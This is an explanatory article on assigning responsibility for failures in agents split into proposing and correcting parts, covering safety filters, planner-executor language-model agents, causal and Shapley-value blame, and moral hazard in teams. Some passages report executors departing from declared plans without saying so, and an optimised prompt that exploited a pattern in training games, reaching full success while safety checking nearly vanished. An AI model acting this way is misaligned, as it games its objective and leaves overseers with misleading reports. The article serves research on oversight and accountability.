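# Assigning responsibility in agents split into proposing and correcting components

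## How agents are divided into a part that proposes and a part that corrects

Many automated systems that act in the world consist of two parts. One part suggests what to do next, such as a movement, an intermediate goal or a written plan. The other can accept, alter, replace or refuse the suggestion. A learned controller may perform well without offering any guarantee of safety, so engineers add a mechanism to check its output. A single language model may lose track of a long task while it is also choosing individual mouse clicks, so they give the planning to one model and the clicking to another. Where mistakes would be serious, they often have a person make the final check.

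The *proposer* suggests an action, and the *corrector* can change, replace or refuse it before it takes effect. The suggestion is the *proposed action* $u$, and the action taken after any correction is the *executed action* $a$. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which the corrector changes the proposal, so a corrector that alters 30 of 1,000 proposed actions has an intervention rate of 3 per cent. The rate does not measure how large the changes are or whether they are improvements. A rate near zero can mean that the proposals are good or that the corrector lets bad ones through.

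*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one common version of such an agent as a composite function, in which hand-built outer logic acts on a language model's output $u$ to give the final action $a$. An observer could compare $u$ with $a$ at the boundary between the model and the outer logic, and so ask which side a failure came from. The paper contrasts this design with "model-native" agents, which have no such internal boundary because training has moved planning and tool use inside a single model.

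### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the research on two-part agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The definitions below follow Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025). At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action given the state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters to increase the total reward.

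Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them. The *value function* deals with this by giving each state the total future reward to expect from it under a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 15 steps from now is worth about 0.86 now. A robot arm that has just gripped a part has received no reward yet, but its state has a high value because delivery has become likely.

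A *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of the environment, consists of the possible states and actions, the rewards, and the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The model assumes that the agent fully observes the state and that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Standard methods also assume that these probabilities stay the same while the agent learns, which tends not to hold for two-part agents.

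Learning is *on-policy* when the experience comes from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* when it can come from elsewhere, such as an older version of the policy or the logs of another system. Murphy illustrates the difference with two classic algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Both move their estimate of an action's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next action. SARSA uses the next action that the current policy selects, while Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, regardless of what the agent does next. Once a corrector has replaced an action, the experience no longer comes purely from the proposer's policy, even if the training method assumes that it does.

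### Four settings

In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy tries to reach them. For a walking robot that has to cross a room, the high-level policy might output a position one metre ahead, and the low-level policy would drive the joints to get there. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced HIRO, a system in which the high-level policy picks a new goal every $c$ steps and receives the task reward from the environment over those steps, while the low-level policy receives a separate reward for reaching the goal. Murphy calls this arrangement "reward hiding" because only the high-level policy receives the task reward.

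The low-level policy selects every joint movement, so it determines the executed action and can miss the subgoal or stray from it. In this basic design, it cannot refuse a subgoal. The high-level policy cannot alter a joint movement; it can only set a different subgoal at the next opportunity. The intervention rate has no direct meaning here because the proposal is a destination and the executed action is a movement. The nearest equivalent is how often the low-level policy misses the subgoal.

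A *safety filter* (also known as a shield or run time assurance) checks the actions that a learned controller proposes. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to place objects in a factory, where unrestricted trial and error could damage the arm or hurt a nearby worker. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines the filter as having three parts: a monitor that tests whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor flags it.

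Filters differ in what they substitute for an unsafe action. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish *simplex* filters, which switch to a backup controller, from *active set-invariance* filters, which compute the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the arm swings too fast towards a worker, a simplex filter might stop it, while an active set-invariance filter would slow it just enough. In both designs, the filter can override the proposing component but cannot be overridden by it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes the learned policy as proposing and an independent mechanism as authorising execution.

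Filters also act before a safety rule is about to be broken, because some states break no rule but leave no action that would avoid breaking one next. For example, a car may still be on the road but too close to a wall to stop. The filter therefore keeps the system inside a smaller set of states from which a safe action is still available. An override means that the proposed action would have taken the system out of this set, but a later action might still have prevented an accident.

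Agents built on language models are usually divided into a *planner* and an *executor*. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code). The planner splits the request into two steps, going to the Contributors section and then identifying and following the top contributor. The executor turns each step into a click on the page. After every executor step, the planner writes a new plan that takes account of what has changed, so once the page has shown who the top contributor is, the new plan can name that person.

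Correction can run in both directions in this setting. The executor chooses the click and may depart from the plan without signalling that it has done so. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure this gap between plan and action. The executor may also object openly. In the agents examined in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it can report that a subgoal is blocked and hand it back to the planner, which then revises it. Some designs add a further component, such as the supervisor in *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026), which assesses each action after the executor has taken it and passes its reasons to the planner. The planner then keeps or rewrites the plan, so the supervisor can affect only later actions.

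The remaining setting is a person who supervises automation. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while a safety driver sat in the car to take over if needed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this case and that of a clinician who receives treatment recommendations from a software tool. Both people can override the machine, but the recommendation has no effect until the clinician acts on it, whereas the car's manoeuvre goes ahead unless the driver intervenes in time. Porter and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect an instantaneous takeover, so the driver has more authority on paper than a driver can exercise in practice.

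The roles can also be reversed. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for motor racing in which the human driver proposes actions and the automatic system corrects them, changing them as little as possible.

### Cause, credit and answerability

After a failure, asking which part was responsible can mean asking at least three questions, which often have different answers: what caused the failure, which part training should change, and who is answerable for it.

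To meet Porter and colleagues' standard for cause, an actor need only have been one cause of an event, not the sole or most important one. In the Arizona crash, the automated driving system and the driver's failure to intervene both qualify. In a two-part agent, the proposer and corrector will often both qualify too, because a harmful action usually needs the proposer to produce it and the corrector to let it through.

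Whoever trains or repairs the system must decide which part to change. In reinforcement learning, this problem is called *credit assignment*, which means dividing a shared reward among components or steps so that each can learn. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, shows that a single score at the end of a task is poorly suited to this, because one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang also warns against using "credit" for different quantities, such as how well a step predicts success and how much it causally contributed.

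Knowing what caused an error is not enough to decide what to change. Suppose a planner sometimes issues impossible subgoals. The error is the planner's, but it may be easier to train the executor to hand those subgoals back than to train the planner never to issue them. Likewise, a more attentive driver and a vehicle with better safeguards were both possible remedies after the Arizona crash.

Answerability concerns people and institutions. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of civilian harm from military teams of humans and AI, cites a declaration on responsible AI that distinguishes what caused an event from who must answer for it, who is legally liable and who had a duty to act. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties. It has no legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise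 and so is not a moral agent. They write that most philosophers agree that AI systems are not moral agents, though for different reasons. They also hold that a person who helped cause an outcome is morally responsible for it only if they could have chosen differently and foreseen the consequences.

The legal outcome in Arizona shows that not everyone who contributes to a failure has to answer for it. Porter and colleagues write that the safety driver had been negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures, and Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge. They call this a "liability sink", in which the nearest human operator bears the legal liability for a wider failure, and use "moral crumple zone" for the moral counterpart, in which that person absorbs the blame. An engineer who holds a planner or a filter responsible can therefore only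 be making a claim about cause or about what to change. That claim does not relieve any person or company of having to answer for the result.

### One score for two parts that adapt to each other

Evaluations usually score only the components' joint behaviour, which makes it harder to trace a failure to one of them. Oota and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because the executor departed from a sound plan or because it faithfully carried out an unsuitable one, and that the final success rate does not distinguish the two. A success can also hide the proposer's fault, since an executor may repair a poor plan or a filter may catch a reckless command.

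The same problem affects training. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that giving every agent the shared reward improves the whole system on average, but the updates are noisy because each one also reflects chance variation in what the other agents do. With language models, more things may deserve a share of the credit, including roles, messages and even the decision to create another agent (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, 2026).

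Some failures are hard to attribute to either part. Li and colleagues describe a run of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The planner and the executor received the same picture of the board, but the executor read one box as a column further right than it was. It pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable. The planner's subgoal and the executor's move each made sense given that part's reading of the board. One could equally blame the misreading or a design that never compared the two readings.

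A further difficulty is that each part learns in an environment that contains the other. Let $C(a \mid s, u)$ be the probability that the corrector executes $a$ when the proposer suggests $u$ in state $s$. From the proposer's side, the chance that state $s'$ comes next is

$$p_C(s' \mid s, u) = \sum_a C(a \mid s, u)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The proposer experiences only the combined effect of the physical world, represented by $p$, and the corrector, represented by $C$. If the corrector never changes, this combination is stable and the proposer can learn to do well in it, but what it learns suits the world *with* that corrector in place. For example, a controller whose filter always brakes in time may not learn to brake, which is why Hamilton and colleagues test their agents with and without the filter.

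If the corrector changes too, $p_C$ shifts while the proposer is still learning. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) describes how, in hierarchical agents, each update to the low-level policy alters both the rewards and the state changes that follow from a given subgoal, so stored experience goes out of date. In *co-adaptation*, each component changes in response to the other's behaviour, which can happen through training or habit. For example, a safety driver who has watched a car handle a junction correctly a hundred times may watch less closely the next time. Engineers sometimes deliberately design one component to adapt to the other. *Safety with Agency* mentions "filter-aware" motion planning, in which the robot's policy includes predictions of what the filter will do.

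Adaptation of this kind can improve the joint result, and is often meant to, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. Murphy notes that when both levels of a hierarchy are learning, it is hard to separate the effect of the high-level policy's choices from that of changes in the low-level policy. If the walking robot starts to fall more often, the task reward drops whether the subgoals have become worse or the low-level policy has changed so that subgoals which used to work no longer suit it.

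## What makes one component responsible for a joint failure

Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have developed several rules for dividing responsibility for a joint outcome, and these rules can give different results for the same failure. To compare them, suppose that a proposer suggests a wrong action on 10 per cent of steps and that its corrector misses 20 per cent of those errors. The corrector fixes every error it detects and never makes a correct proposal wrong. In 1,000 steps, the proposer makes 100 errors and the corrector fixes 80 of them. The remaining 20 cause the agent to fail on 2 per cent of steps.

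### The but-for test

Under the *but-for test*, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls it the standard test in law. It applies to claims about particular events, such as that faulty brakes caused this accident, not to general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer. Some benchmarks for language-model agents use a version of the test to find the decisive error, the step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success.

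In the example, both components fail the test on each of the 20 failed steps, because a correct proposal would have left no error to catch and a better corrector would have caught the error. Making either component perfect would remove all 2 percentage points of failure. This is useful to an engineer, who can fix the agent at either end, but it does not show which component is worse. The result would be the same if the proposer erred on 40 per cent of steps and the corrector missed only 5 per cent of the errors.

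The but-for test does not work when either of two faults would have caused the failure on its own. Suppose a planner sends an executor to the wrong web page, and the executor has a bug that makes it click the wrong button on any page. Fixing only the plan or only the bug would not prevent the failure, so neither component is a but-for cause. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. The lightning and the match are both but-for causes if the fire needed both, but neither is if either alone would have been enough.

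Timing can also make the but-for test misleading. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a but-for cause, although most people would call it the cause.

### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, handle these cases with *structural equations*. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, so an analyst can set a variable by hand and work out what would have followed. In Halpern's 2015 version of their definition, an event $X$ is an *actual cause* of an outcome if three conditions hold:

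1. $X$ and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if $X$ had been different while some set of other variables (possibly none) kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

In Suzy's case, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause. Either the lightning or the match could have started the fire alone, so the two together are the cause and each is "part of a cause". The same is true of the bad plan and the buggy executor.

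*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) compares Suzy to a car's autopilot, Billy to the driver overseeing it, and the bottle to an injured pedestrian. The comparison fits only if the driver would also have hit the pedestrian. If an attentive driver would have braked in time, the injury required both the autopilot's error and the driver's inattention, just as the fire required both lightning and a match.

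Every but-for cause is also an actual cause under Halpern's definition, so both components still count as causes in the 10 and 20 per cent example. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a *degree of responsibility*, equal to $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing $X$ alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one supporter could reverse the result, so each has degree 1/6.

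Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If three filters all flag the same dangerous command, each has degree 1/3 for the safe outcome, and the system would still have been safe if any two had missed it. For the 20 failures in the running example, the proposer and the corrector both have degree 1. The degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1.

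The result also depends on how the analyst models the event. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, and 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. It drops to 1/2 again if the analyst rules out as unreasonable a scenario in which Billy's accurate throw misses. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the "right" one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. In one of his test cases, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms were enough to kill them, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition, though the law would typically count B as a contributor.

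Another of Halpern's cases is closer to two components that adapt to each other. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. But the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote. Halpern agrees that the verdict seems unreasonable and suggests excluding comparisons with abnormal situations, such as one in which the assassin poisons the coffee even without the antidote.

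A similar problem arises when a racing controller takes a bend fast because its filter will brake. The filter prevents a crash at that speed, but a controller trained without the filter might have slowed down by itself. In that case, the filter also helped create the danger.

### Agents that act in turn

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that excluding abnormal situations is not enough when agents respond to one another. The model in the title extends the Markov decision process to several agents, each of which sees only part of what is going on. An agent's *information state* is whatever it bases its decision on. The paper rewrites the model as structural equations in which each state, observation and action follows from earlier ones plus random noise. An analyst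 who knows the noise from a real run can change one action and replay the rest.

They give a counterexample to each of the earlier definitions. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a diner's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the diner dies. If one removes that act and replays the run, the assassin uses the second chance instead. Preventing the death therefore takes two changes, and the but-for cause consists of the first poisoning together with the later decision not to poison. They find this odd because the assassin would have made the decision that needs changing only in the altered run.

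In the other counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the diner's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. The bodyguard's choice is a cause of death under Halpern's definition because, with the poisoned wine held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the diner. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

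The paper's definition starts from a minimal set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the run with those changes. Otherwise it is a *contingency*, a background condition that also has to change. Under this definition, the first poisoning is the cause in one story and the poisoning of the wine is the cause in the other. With a planner and an executor, the executor's mistake would be a contingency if preventing the failure required changing both the plan and the mistake, since a different plan would have changed what the executor knew.

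Triantafyllou and colleagues also close a loophole in the degree of responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, the persistent assassin has degree 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1, so an agent could lower its degree by being ready to do more harm. The revised rule does not count the agent's own contingencies, so both assassins get degree 1. The loophole would matter if engineers used such a score to train or select components.

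A test of how often the definitions disagree used 250 simulated card games, each played over several rounds by a team of two agents against two opponents. By the paper's criterion, when the two agents made 12 decisions between them, Halpern's definition wrongly counted at least two of the 12 as parts of causes in half or more of the games, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by at most 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method. Even simple games had many possible explanations. A five-round draw, for example, had 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency.

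The calculation requires the analyst to know each agent's policy and the noise in the original run. Different sets of equations can fit the same observed behaviour but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and Radanovic add that exact attribution takes too much computation in realistic systems, so they approximate it with a search over alternative actions. When they cannot recover the noise from the record of a run, they average over plausible values. They found that this can give a poor approximation even with unlimited computing time, because too many values may fit the record.

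### The Shapley value and the choice of baseline

An engineer may want to divide up a failure *rate* instead of explaining single failures. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, does this by improving the components one at a time, recording how much each change helps, and averaging over every possible order. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the blame of component $i$ among $n$ components as

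$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}} - \Delta_S\right].$$

Here $S$ is any group of components without $i$, and $\Delta_S$ is how much performance would improve if that group switched to its best possible behaviour while the rest stayed the same. With two components there are only two orders, each with weight 1/2.

The running example gives these failure rates:

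| | Actual corrector | Perfect corrector | No corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual proposer | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Perfect proposer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula compares the agent with one made of two perfect components. Whichever component the engineer perfects first removes 2 points of failure, and the other then has nothing left to remove:

$$\beta_{\text{proposer}} = \tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(0) = 1, \qquad \beta_{\text{corrector}} = \tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(0) = 1.$$

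Each component therefore gets 1 of the 2 points.

Now take a perfect proposer and no corrector as the baseline. This agent never fails either. Introducing the actual proposer first raises the failure rate from 0 to 10 per cent, and adding the actual corrector then lowers it to 2 per cent. In the other order, adding the corrector changes nothing, and introducing the actual proposer raises the rate from 0 to 2 per cent. The averages are

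$$\text{proposer: } \tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(2) = +6, \qquad \text{corrector: } \tfrac12(-8) + \tfrac12(0) = -4.$$

The total is still 2 points, but the proposer is now responsible for 6 and the corrector gets credit for removing 4. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the corrector with a perfect corrector and the second compares it with no corrector. The split of responsibility depends on this baseline, so a Shapley value means little without a stated baseline.

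The equal split also doesn't show which component is less reliable. When a failure needs both an error and a miss, perfecting either component would prevent every failure, so the formula always splits the blame equally. A proposer that errs on 40 per cent of steps and a corrector that misses 5 per cent of errors would also get 1 point each. Halving either component's error rate halves the failures, so an engineer deciding what to improve would do better to start with whichever rate is cheaper to halve.

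The main argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem, which Triantafyllou and colleagues restate for their setting. It is the only method with three properties:

- The blame adds up to the total loss of performance.
- Components that contribute equally get equal blame.
- A component's blame depends only on what it adds to each group, and never falls when those contributions rise.

Other methods lack at least one of these properties. The simplest blames each component for the full gain from improving it alone. In the example, each component gets 2 points of blame, for a total of 4 points of blame for 2 points of failure. The Banzhaf index, which weights all groups equally, can also assign too much blame, though it equals the Shapley value when there are only two components. The theorem takes the comparison with best possible behaviour as given, so it does not determine which baseline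 to use.

The Shapley value can also, awkwardly, assign a component more blame when that component improves the joint result. Suppose the best possible planner and executor would together complete 100 per cent of tasks. The actual planner writes detailed plans, which the actual executor follows badly, and together they complete 60 per cent. The best executor could complete 100 per cent with those plans, while the best planner could complete only 70 per cent with the actual executor. The planner's blame is $\tfrac12(70-60) + \tfrac12(100-100) = 5$ points, and the executor's is 35.

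The planner then switches to cruder plans that suit the weak executor. Success rises to 65 per cent, but even a perfect executor could now reach only 75 per cent. The planner's blame rises to $\tfrac12(70-65) + \tfrac12(100-75) = 15$ points, and the executor's falls to 20. Triantafyllou and colleagues regard this kind of result as a defect because it discourages improvement, and they propose a method that avoids it but leaves some of the loss unassigned. Still, the higher figure could help an overseer see that the planner has adapted to this executor's weaknesses and would limit a better one.

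An analyst often has to estimate how the components behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a component should never get more blame merely because the analyst is uncertain about that behavior, and they show how to adjust each method to prevent this. In their simulations, methods that assigned more total blame were usually less robust to such uncertainty.

### Blame for an unmet duty

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that methods based on actual causation and Shapley values put too much blame on whoever contributes most. They would instead measure an AI system against the standard it ought to meet. The objection is only partly right about the Shapley value as Triantafyllou and colleagues define it, because a component that does most of the work gets no blame if it does that work perfectly. The objection is stronger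 against using perfection as the baseline, because a proposer then gets blamed even for errors that no available proposer could have avoided.

Chockler and Halpern had already allowed for standards to some extent with their *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman who fired it has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for the patient's death is zero if judged by what the doctor knew, but high if judged by what the doctor *should* have known.

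Qi and colleagues apply this kind of standard to a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person to decide. The person is responsible for errors in flagged cases. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for errors in the cases the AI decides, even when the person would have made the same error.

In a test of the scheme on chest X-rays, a weak neural network served as the AI and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. The system made 158 errors. The stronger network would have avoided 73 of them, none of which the weak network had flagged. The stronger network would also have made the other 85, of which the weak one had flagged only 2. Under the scheme, the AI and the designer are therefore responsible for the 156 unflagged errors, although flagging would have prevented only 73 of them.

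One reason to count the other 83 is that the AI cannot determine in advance when a doctor will do better, so a duty to flag uncertain cases has to cover some in which flagging does not help. But the count depends heavily on the chosen duty, and no real doctor took part in the test. The scheme also assigns responsibility to the AI itself. If AI systems have no duties, as Porter and colleagues hold, only the designer's part of that responsibility could involve answerability.

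A component's duty can also serve as the baseline. Suppose the specification for the running example allows the proposer to err on 10 per cent of steps and the corrector to miss 10 per cent of errors. An agent exactly at these limits would fail on 1 per cent of steps, but the agent in the example fails on 2 per cent. The proposer is within its limit, so the extra percentage point is due to the corrector. If the limits were 5 per cent for the proposer and 20 per cent for the corrector, the extra point would be due to the proposer. In both cases, the remaining point is within the limits, and the people who accepted those limits would have to answer for it. Because someone has to set and defend a duty, the choice of baseline is easier to see and dispute.

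These measures are not moral judgements. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, point out that Chockler and Halpern's degrees leave out how good or bad the outcomes are, what else the agent could have done and what it intended. A person can also have a duty but little influence over the result, and researchers have measured human supervisors' influence separately.

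### Sharing the reward for a joint result

Dividing responsibility also affects future behaviour, because training rewards components for their joint results. The economist Bengt Holmström showed that simply sharing out those results cannot work in general. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considers a team whose members choose how much effort to make when only their total output is visible. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, spells out the assumptions:

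- The team has $n > 1$ members, and its output $x$ depends only on their efforts, with no element of chance. Output rises smoothly with each member's effort and is a concave function of the efforts, so extra effort never brings increasing returns.
- Each member's utility is their payment minus the cost of their effort. That cost rises smoothly and never at a decreasing rate.
- The *efficient* efforts, which maximise output minus the total cost of effort, are above zero for every member and leave a surplus.
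- Member $i$ receives a payment $s_i(x)$ that depends only on total output.

The payments must also satisfy *budget balance*, which means that they add up to exactly the output, whatever it is:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x) = x \quad \text{for all } x \ge 0.$$

Holmström proved that no sharing rule with budget balance makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, where no member can gain by changing only their own effort. Under a smooth sharing rule, a member makes the efficient effort only if they receive the full value of the last bit of output they add, so every $s_i$ must have slope 1 at the efficient output. But budget balance requires the slopes to add up to 1, so they can't all equal 1 when there are two or more members.

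Border's full proof also covers rules that are not smooth. Because nobody can tell who slacked off, a small drop in output has to reduce every member's pay by enough to deter slacking. Total pay would have to fall by about $n$ times the drop in output, but under budget balance it falls by exactly that drop.

For example, suppose a check takes the corrector 6 units of effort and adds 10 units to the joint output. If the two components share output equally, the corrector gains 5 units of output for 6 units of effort, so it skips the check, although checking would leave the team 4 units better off.

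A team can avoid the problem by giving up budget balance. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus larger than their cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. The team then has to forgo any output below that level. Holmström concluded that this gives the principal, who sets the team's pay, the new role of running payment schemes that do not balance. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the theorem also requires members to value money in proportion to its amount. If they are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose, a balanced scheme that punishes a random member after a shortfall can work. Neither scheme rules out other equilibria in which members make too little effort.

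Most systems that train components together can avoid the theorem's conclusion because the designer can give the same reward to every component. If two components each receive the full joint score $x$, their rewards add up to $2x$, and each gets the full value of whatever it adds. The shared reward that Ben-Gal and Tong studied works this way. HIRO's separate reward for reaching subgoals also avoids dividing the task reward. A designer who can see each proposal and correction can also reward them directly, so effort need not be hidden. The theorem still applies when its assumptions hold and the components have to divide a fixed amount, as when companies supply different parts of an agent and split the revenue.

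*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests language-model agents in a game where one agent can pay to discover a hazard that threatens another. Checking costs a fee and means giving up a local reward of 0.35. With a fee of 0.10, the agent loses 0.45 in total, while the team gains 1.00. Checking therefore always helps the team, but an agent that maximises its private share of the joint payoff benefits only if it receives more than 45 per cent of the gain. Each model made 3,015 decisions at various fees and shares, with its partner's behaviour fixed in advance.

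GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra started checking at almost exactly the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Nemotron checked in none of 405 decisions just below the threshold and in 404 of 405 just above it. Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of the cases where checking lowered its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Because Malenfant stated the payoffs, the experiment tests how models respond to known incentives, not what they would learn through training.

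Malenfant also found that rewarding the joint outcome can nearly eliminate checking. With an automatic prompt-improvement method, another model, Muse Spark 1.1, raised its team success from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but its rate of checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new prompt relied on a pattern in the training games, in which the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.

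Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, replays each game with and without the check, using pairs of games that look the same but have different hidden hazards. It rewards a check only for the difference it makes. The five models optimised this way kept checking when the pattern changed, though the three smaller open-weight models often failed to act on the warnings.

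## Finding the faulty component in a planner-executor language-model agent

When a language-model agent fails, its developers usually have a log of what each component wrote and did, and they want to know which component to fix. The causal definitions above rely on equations for what would otherwise have happened, and nobody has such equations for a language model. Developers can instead judge from the log themselves, ask another model to do so, or change one step and rerun the agent. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for identifying the component and step responsible for a failure.

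### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. Take a failed run $\tau$ in which component $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Replace the mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps to follow correctly from the change. Call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$, and let $Z = 1$ stand for failure and $Z = 0$ for success. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

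$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

This is the but-for test applied to a single step. When several mistakes in one run pass the test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. The choice is a convention, because the test gives no reason to prefer the earliest.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of questions that take several steps to answer, such as searching websites and reading files. Magentic-One produced 58 of the runs. In this system, a planner called the Orchestrator gives instructions to specialised executors such as WebSurfer, which operates a web browser. The other 126 runs came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent put together for each question.

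Three experts read the logs to find the decisive errors, without rerunning the agents. This took them about 84 hours in total. Each labelled a third of the runs and marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work.

The experts' written guidelines also differ from the formal definition. If several components made mistakes, an expert following the guidelines chooses the one that made "the most serious mistake" and marks that component's first mistake. Suppose a planner sends the executor to a slightly outdated web page at step 2, and the executor badly misreads a table there at step 9. If correcting either mistake would have saved the run, the planner's mistake at step 2 is the one to mark under the definition, but an expert following the guidelines could reasonably choose the executor's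 at step 9.

### The earliest error or the missed check

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They attribute a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. If a later component has the job of catching an error, the run is still recoverable until that component acts, so they attribute the failure to that component if it misses the error.

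Suppose a user asks an agent to book a museum visit on the day entry is free. At step 2 the planner writes that entry is free on Mondays, although the free day is Tuesday. At step 4 a checker, instructed to verify the facts in each plan, approves the plan. At step 5 the executor books Monday.

Under the earliest-error rule, the planner is responsible at step 2, because a correct fact there would have led to the right booking. The checker's approval is also a decisive error, but it comes later. Under the missed-check rule, the checker is responsible at step 4, because the false fact from step 2 was still recoverable.

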